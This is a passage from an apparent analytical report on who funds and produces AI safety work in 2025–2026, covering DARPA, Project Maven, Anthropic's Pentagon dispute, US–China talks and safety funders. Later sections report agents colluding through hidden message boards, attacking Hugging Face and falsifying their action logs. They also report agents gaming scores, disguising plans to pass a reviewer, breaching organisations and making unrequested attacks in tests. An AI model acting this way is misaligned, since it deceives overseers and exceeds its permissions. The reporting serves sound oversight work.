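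Another programme, Assured Autonomy, dealt with learning systems inside machines such as aircraft. One team built a neural network to steer a taxiing aircraft and added independent monitors, and the aircraft stayed safe even when the network had defects. A third programme, GARD, worked on defences against deceptive inputs, such as a patterned sticker that makes an image classifier mislabel an object. It produced free tools for testing these defences, and DARPA handed the programme's results to the department's AI office in 2024.

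The results are easiest to measure in the AI Cyber Challenge, which offered $29.5 million in prizes for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. At the final in August 2025, the competing systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. The average cost was about $152 a task, and the teams released their systems for anyone to use. The prize money was nearly three times what Musk gave FLI in 2015, but it paid for using AI to secure other software rather than for keeping AI under control.

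More recent programmes come closer to that subject. AI Quantified, which began in 2024, aims to develop mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can and can't do. If it works, it would make safety easier to measure, a difficulty that Askell and colleagues raised. SABER, announced in 2025, is building a team to find weaknesses in the military's own battlefield AI by attacking it. ASIMOV develops ways to measure how ethically difficult a task is for an autonomous weapon and whether the weapon is ready for it.

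In the Moment, a DARPA programme that began in 2022, is perhaps the most revealing example. It studies decisions on which trusted experts disagree, such as whom to treat first when a small unit has many casualties, and tries to match an algorithm's choices to those of a decision-maker the military trusts. This is a recognisable form of alignment, and the methods might well transfer to civilian AI, but the military chooses whose values the algorithm copies.

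None of these programmes is mainly about the risk that a highly capable system will hide its aims or resist being switched off. A military funder has little reason to pay for research on that risk while its systems do narrow jobs. Donors who care about it would still have to fund the research themselves or persuade developers to do it. DARPA's money does spare donors some of the cost of work on testing and robustness, though they were unlikely to outspend DARPA there anyway.

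### Google and Project Maven

The Defense Department now buys much of its AI from companies, so what those companies are willing to sell partly limits what it can do. Google's staff were the first to test this on a large scale. In 2017 the department started Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage, and Google supplied some of the technology. When employees found out, more than 3,000 signed a letter in April 2018 saying that Google should not be in the business of war. About a dozen resigned.

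In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It also published AI principles, promising not to design AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It kept the right to work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

In October 2018, Google withdrew from the bidding for a military cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles it had pledged to follow. But other contractors took over its work on Maven, and the military got its image analysis.

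On 4 February 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and his colleague James Manyika justified this by saying that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead it. Hassabis and his co-founders had reportedly made a ban on military use a condition of selling DeepMind to Google in 2014.

Google's new principles call for human oversight and for following widely accepted principles of international law, but they do not rule out weapons. The old pledge had lasted more than six and a half years, much longer than Anthropic's promise to pause. It may have lasted partly because military work was a small business for Google. In 2018 managers told staff that the Maven contract was worth $9 million, although leaked internal emails showed that they hoped for far more. By 2025 the Defense Department was offering large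 contracts for general-purpose models, and several of Google's rivals wanted them.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic was one of those rivals. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the department began using Anthropic's model Claude in March 2025, under terms written for government customers, and signed a $200 million contract with the company in July. In September the department insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". By Anthropic's account of the negotiations, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company then gave up every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

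The department had a reasonable case. Laws passed by elected representatives already limit what soldiers may do, and a commander cannot plan an operation around software whose supplier may object halfway through. The department could also point to incidents reported in Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), in which Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic said that a possible operation would break its terms of use.

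Anthropic based its case partly on reliability, which armed forces say they want. Amodei wrote that current AI systems were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and that the department had not accepted his company's offer to work with it on improving them. He also thought the law lagged far behind what AI made possible in surveillance, since a government could legally buy scattered records about millions of people and have a model assemble them.

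Hegseth ended the bargaining quickly. In January 2026 he ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave him until the 27th to accept the term, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later an official ordered its removal within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from the court opinion.

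Within about a day of the deadline, OpenAI had its own agreement with the department. OpenAI said that it also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. But its published wording on weapons applies only where law or department policy requires human control, and it cites the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. That directive permits autonomous weapons that pass review, so OpenAI's limit is looser than the one Anthropic had asked for. The department could replace a supplier that held out, as it had replaced Google.

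#### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two laws. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down the first designation, which was made under a law about the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a military system. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.

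The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" what the government buys. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The majority held that the law applies even if the supplier has no hostile motive. It also rejected the claim of retaliation, finding that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought this law required malicious intent too.

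The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military version of Claude once it was in use. The majority still found a risk, partly because the way Anthropic trains Claude could itself constrain military operations, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). By this reasoning, a developer that teaches its model to refuse certain requests, even for good reasons, may have made it a security risk under the law.

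A buyer can turn down a product that might not do the job, but the exclusion also keeps other companies from using Claude in their work for the department, so Anthropic lost more than its own contract. The government had penalised a company for restraint, and every other developer could see the consequences. But the dispute was about how the military may use a model, not about pausing or testing one, so the department might still welcome a developer that is careful in those ways.

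The legal position was still unsettled in late November 2026. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A think tank close to President Trump urged the judges to refuse, citing the company's warnings about the dangers of AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). If that tactic works, developers will have a reason to keep quiet about such dangers. The government also filed an opposition on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

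Until the court decides, the exclusion under the 2018 law stands, and The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) advises military contractors to treat it as an active requirement. The California judge's permanent injunction against the other designation also stands. Contractors don't have to remove Claude automatically, but must if a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

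### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The department wanted its suppliers to drop limits largely because it expects China's armed forces to accept none. An understanding between the two governments would weaken that argument. They held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 and 26 September, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The main difference between them is that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese government calls it AI.

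Such a channel could be useful if AI agents from one country accidentally broke into the other's power grid, because the first government would need to explain quickly that it had not ordered an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche made this argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The same report quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, asking whether the text defines an incident and who would staff each end of the channel. Two days before Trump and Xi met again, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

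Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC that both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details of what they would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

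The military understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's account is vaguer than Bessent's. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua, the state news agency, which reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". That wording is broader than Bessent's in that it could cover loss of control in general, but it doesn't mention any military system. Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the new element is the wider range of operations, which only the American side has described.

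Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* pointed out that a person could be "involved" by approving a whole campaign or by confirming every strike. Neither government has said which it means, or how the other could check. Satellite images can be used to count missile silos, but not to check whether an officer read a machine's recommendation before accepting it. By contrast, the two navies in 1972 chose to restrict something both could see.

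The chip rivalry continued. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent called the American laboratories' lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought Trump's confidence in that lead gave him more room to talk, but considered an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

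So far the two governments have made one commitment that outsiders could check. They agreed to talk again by November, and their leaders did discuss AI in Shenzhen. The incident channel could be the second such commitment. When Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, operators at both ends began testing it every hour and could tell at once if nobody answered.

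## Which safety results came from developers and which from outside

If a shared commitment could replace independent safety funding, developers would pay for the safety work their systems need and publish the results, including the embarrassing ones. Their spending and published findings can test this, although outsiders can't see everything the companies spend or find.

### Who pays for safety work

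Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest independent funder. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and the training of new people at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Many of these grants cover several years, so recipients will spend less in 2026 than the amount committed. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, will receive more than $70 million over two years.

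The best guide to the other funders is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the donation platform Manifund keeps up to date. Its table of 1 November covers 13 funders, including the OpenAI Foundation, which is not independent because it owns a large stake in OpenAI. The figures for the other twelve total about $570 million in 2025 and $1.6 billion in 2026.

| Source of money | 2025 | 2026 | How firm the figure is |
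|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve philanthropic funders | About $570 million | About $1.6 billion | Estimates and plans, with some double counting |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nothing | About $250 million | An estimate, since the foundation had not listed its AI safety grants by November |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million | £60 million, before a later increase | A government plan for the financial years starting in April |
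| Developers' own safety work | Unknown | Unknown | No developer publishes a comparable figure |

The philanthropic total is rough. Some money appears twice, for example when Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that also makes grants. The $200 million for Longview Philanthropy comes from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. Coefficient Giving's public database listed about $287 million of relevant grants for 2026 by November. The database omitted at least $240 million that Coefficient Giving had announced elsewhere, including the Redwood grant and $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Outsiders can therefore trace only a little over half of the $1 billion.

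About three-fifths of the $1.6 billion comes from Coefficient Giving, which is funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Safety research as a whole now depends more heavily on one couple than SIAI depended on Peter Thiel in 2011. Several large donors have also had a financial interest in a developer. When Anthropic announced its first big funding round in 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor and Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the organisation now called Macroscopic among the others. The funders linked to these four account for about $1.2 billion of the 2026 total. The four may since have sold or given away their shares, and Coefficient Giving now gives away its equity in AI companies by default to keep its policy work free of a financial interest.

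Growing concern about AI has mostly led existing donors to give more. In July, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time, and that the recent rise in public attention had not yet brought in much money from new donors.

#### Governments

A government institute is a third kind of funder. Unlike a developer, it doesn't sell AI models, and it doesn't need to please a donor. The main example is Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests the most powerful models before their release. The science department, DSIT, planned to give it £60 million (roughly $80 million) a year until 2029/30. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government announced another £120 million on 24 October 2026, but gives no timetable. If that money is spread over four years, the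 institute will have about £90 million a year.

That is a large budget for a testing organisation, but it does not make the institute independent of developers. The same British budget included £165 million for research on AI and biological threats. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are providing up to £200 million in model access and credits, so the companies' contribution could be worth more than the government's. The institute also runs the Alignment Project, a research fund of over £27 million. Its backers include charities, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, so its grants are difficult to assign to any one kind of funder.

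A government can also pay for work that neither donors nor developers could easily do. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue. A state body might eventually have a legal right to see a company's records, but no British law currently requires a developer to give the AI Security Institute a model to test.

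#### Developers

Developers do not publish how much they spend on safety, and any figure would depend on what they chose to count. For example, training a model on people's judgements makes it less likely to help with a crime and also makes it easier to sell, so a company could count all of the cost as safety spending or none of it.

In an announcement with its partner Accenture, Anthropic said it plans to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, or at least $200 million a year. Outsiders cannot audit this spending. A guess from staff numbers gives a similar order of magnitude. About 5,600 people listed Anthropic as their employer on LinkedIn in July. If one in twenty worked on safety, and each cost $1 million a year including computing, Anthropic would be spending about $280 million a year. At one in fifty, it would be spending about $110 million. Both figures would exceed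 the UK institute's planned budget for 2026, but the shares are invented.

Developers also give some money to outside researchers. The Frontier Model Forum set up an AI Safety Fund of over $10 million in 2023, but the fund has announced no new grantees in 2026 and appears to be winding down. Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies use, promised British safety and security researchers computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years. Some laboratories have several kinds of funder. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists Coefficient Giving, Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, Schmidt Sciences, a Georgetown University centre and the Forum's fund as supporters of FAR.AI, a non-profit.

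Developers may well spend more on safety than all donors combined, but a donor who stopped funding safety work on that assumption would be relying on a number that nobody can check.

### Findings from each side

The findings of the summer of 2026 allow a closer comparison, because for most of them it is clear who did the work.

| Finding | Who found it | Who paid | Access needed | Would the developer have published it? |
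|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods that reduce ten known faults | Researchers at Anthropic, its fellowship programme and Berkeley | Apparently Anthropic | Mostly public models and paid use of Claude | It did |
| Break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | The two companies | Each company's own records | It did, after the victim had gone public |
| Breaches of three organisations by Claude models | Anthropic | Anthropic | Its own records | It did, nine days after OpenAI's announcement |
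| How OpenAI's agents cooperated and tried to hide their actions | METR and Redwood | Their donors, with free use of an OpenAI model | Internal records and six days on site | Probably in part |
| Attacks nobody had asked for, in simulations with OpenAI's model Astra | UK AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | An unreleased model with some safeguards off | Hard to tell |

Two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, which damaged their reputations and helped bring on investigations. But it would have been difficult for them to stay silent. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible for an attack that Hugging Face had disclosed four days earlier. If OpenAI had kept quiet and somebody else had traced the attack, the scandal would have been far worse.

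### Automated researchers and known faults

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is the best recent example of a developer publishing its own safety work. The researchers asked whether AI agents could do the routine part of alignment research, which consists of proposing a training method, trying it and checking that it works. They chose ten faults, including deception, flattery, leaking private information, and obeying harmful requests disguised to get past a model's rules.

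Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one fault at a time for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, then wrote a short paper describing a new method. If a monitoring program approved the code, the agent used it to train a small public model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions.

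The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves. If a model behaves well 60% of the time before training and 80% afterwards, the method has achieved half the possible improvement and scores 0.5. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which falls below the ordinary average when scores are uneven. Scores of 0.2 and 0.8 average 0.5 but have a geometric mean of 0.4, and if either score is zero, so is the geometric mean. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly made a model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

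For all ten faults, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods they selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In longer conversations with an automated auditor, the trained models nearly always behaved better than the untrained ones.

Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison is less convincing than it looks because the people got one attempt and could not revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues say that this is not a direct comparison.

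Researchers outside a developer could have done most of this work. The test models and benchmarks were public, the code is now public too, and each agent cost about $4 an hour to run. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost about $960 per fault, plus the cost of the computers that train the small models. Many university groups could have afforded this if a company was willing to sell them access to a good enough model.

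An outsider could not have run the last experiment, because it used an unfinished model and Anthropic doesn't hand those out. Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, designed training data to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it found a set of about 2,400 examples that raised the early version's alignment score to 65%. The released model, with Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. The score covers only the ten faults that Sonnet was trying to fix, so the gap between the two models' overall behaviour could be much wider.

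Chen and colleagues also flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a higher score by chance. In some others, an agent disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Anthropic's researchers published this too, although it reflects badly on an Anthropic model.

The method works only when somebody has already identified a fault and built a reliable test for it. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, helped build two of the public benchmarks that Chen and colleagues give as examples, one for deception and one for disguised harmful requests. If agents can now do much of the fixing for about a thousand dollars, the scarcer work becomes discovering new faults and building tests for them, which independent funders have some record of paying for.

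### The Hugging Face investigation

The ten faults do not include what happened in July, when many copies of a model cooperated against the wishes of the people running them. OpenAI investigated with help from the security company CrowdStrike, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that an outside assessment also informed the analysis. That assessment, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out the same day as OpenAI's report. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra worked for METR and Ryan Greenblatt for Redwood, and they took no payment from OpenAI.

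The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had set up a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents mainly wanted to learn how their hacking test was scored so they could fool the scoring, and seemed less interested in stealing the answers. Many also looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records the investigators examined contained small falsifications. A company's security team might have found how the agents got in without asking whether they had tried to deceive their evaluators.

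OpenAI's cooperation largely determined what the investigators could learn. They had planned to spend two days at the company, and for their first two visits they had about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI then gave them 1,196 more complete transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set, and they substantially expanded and revised their report. If OpenAI had not invited them back, the public would have had a less detailed report that could have been called just as independent.

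OpenAI chose the dates the outside investigators could examine and agreed the seven questions with them. OpenAI itself asked for one of the questions, which was whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The investigators found that it had, because perhaps 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible by the permitted method, and agents given those tasks searched widely for ways to cheat. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned repairs were adequate. OpenAI could also remove confidential information, and it removed some details of how it had trained the main model.

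Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own investigation found evidence that training may have played a part in the incident. This question has the most serious consequences for the company's future models, and nobody independent checked its answer. METR wants outside investigators to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether a developer's remedy would work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR admits that this could take weeks or months.

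A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticized OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted companies to give outside investigators the kind of access that American transport accident investigators have, and thought a law should compel any that refused. The investigators were more positive. They thanked OpenAI's staff, nine of whom had spoken to them at some length, and called the exercise an excellent precedent. Both views may be right, since no company had let outsiders look so closely at a failure like this, but the terms still kept the investigators from examining its cause.

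The investigators also relied on OpenAI for their tools. They had over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and could not read them all in six days, so they searched them using about $400,000 worth of free access to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the incident. Wijk and colleagues warned that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and that they might not have noticed if it had lied. Using another company's model might have reduced this risk, but it would have meant giving a rival OpenAI's most sensitive records.

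OpenAI would probably have published the outline of the incident without METR and Redwood, because it was writing its own report, but it might have published less about the agents' motives and attempts at concealment. The two non-profits also stood to gain from being frank. Coefficient Giving mentioned Greenblatt's part in the investigation when it announced its $70 million for Redwood.

### The British tests

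The UK institute often runs its tests before anything has gone wrong. On 28 September, it published results for an unreleased version of OpenAI's Astra with its filters against hacking requests switched off, The Next Web reported that month. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. All the targets were simulated.

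This result is valuable because it measures what the model chose to do, while OpenAI's warnings about Astra mostly concerned what it could do. The institute needed a version of the model that customers never get, and OpenAI supplied it without being legally required to. The public got the figure more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. Users of the ordinary version, with the filters on, face a smaller risk than 29.2% suggests. OpenAI's staff may have seen the same behaviour, but the company had a commercial reason not to dwell on it during launch week.

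Some of the institute's findings reach the public through the companies. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described weaknesses that government testers had found in their safeguards. The British testers had sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on its protections against biological misuse. Anthropic said that a simple patch would not have fixed one especially general way around its safeguards, so it redesigned them. The companies had given the testers unreleased safeguards and internal documents, and published the results after acting on them. This arrangement suits problems that a developer can fix quickly, but it is less well suited to those a developer does not want to fix, because the institute relies on voluntary access.

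### What the published record leaves out

Developers can find far more problems than they publish. Suppose a company's staff find forty problems in a year and publish ten, while outsiders find five and publish them all. Outsiders then account for a third of the published findings but only a ninth of the total. A count of papers or reports therefore cannot show who does most of the safety work. It could mislead in either direction, because a company may publish its successes and keep its failures private.

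People also move between developers and outside organizations, taking their training with them. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became the UK institute's chief scientist, and he now leads Resolution with $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Cotra used to make grants at Open Philanthropy, and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, one of the three researchers behind the automated-researcher study, worked on OpenAI's long-term safety team before he joined Anthropic. Donors have paid for much of the training that leads to such jobs. BlueDot Impact alone has made 1,276 grants to people and projects in AI safety and biosecurity, many of them very small. If someone retrains with a donor's money, joins a developer and finds a serious fault there, the developer gets credit for the finding. If donors had stopped giving in 2015 because developers seemed committed, developers would probably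 have fewer safety researchers today.

Developers also draw on ideas from outside. Chen and colleagues suggest that their agents could next improve AI control, the methods for using an AI system safely even if it is working against its users. Greenblatt and others at Redwood developed this research in 2023 with donors' money. Developers in turn give outsiders models, computing power and former staff, so outside work would also be weaker without them.

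Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for inspections between leading AI companies. Independent supervisors would oversee the inspections, and rivals' staff would help. The inspectors would look for dangers that arise before a model's release, including escapes from a test environment. In the two-developer game, such inspections would give each company the information it needs to be careful. The money to start them would come from outside the companies.

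Outsiders see some internal evidence only after an accident leads them to ask for it. OpenAI has since disclosed that its agents were using unauthorised message boards during training in May. At the investigators' request, it also shared the transcript of an agent that gained administrator rights over one of the company's internal systems on 26 June. The transcript shows the agent discovering a message board nearly two weeks before the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face.
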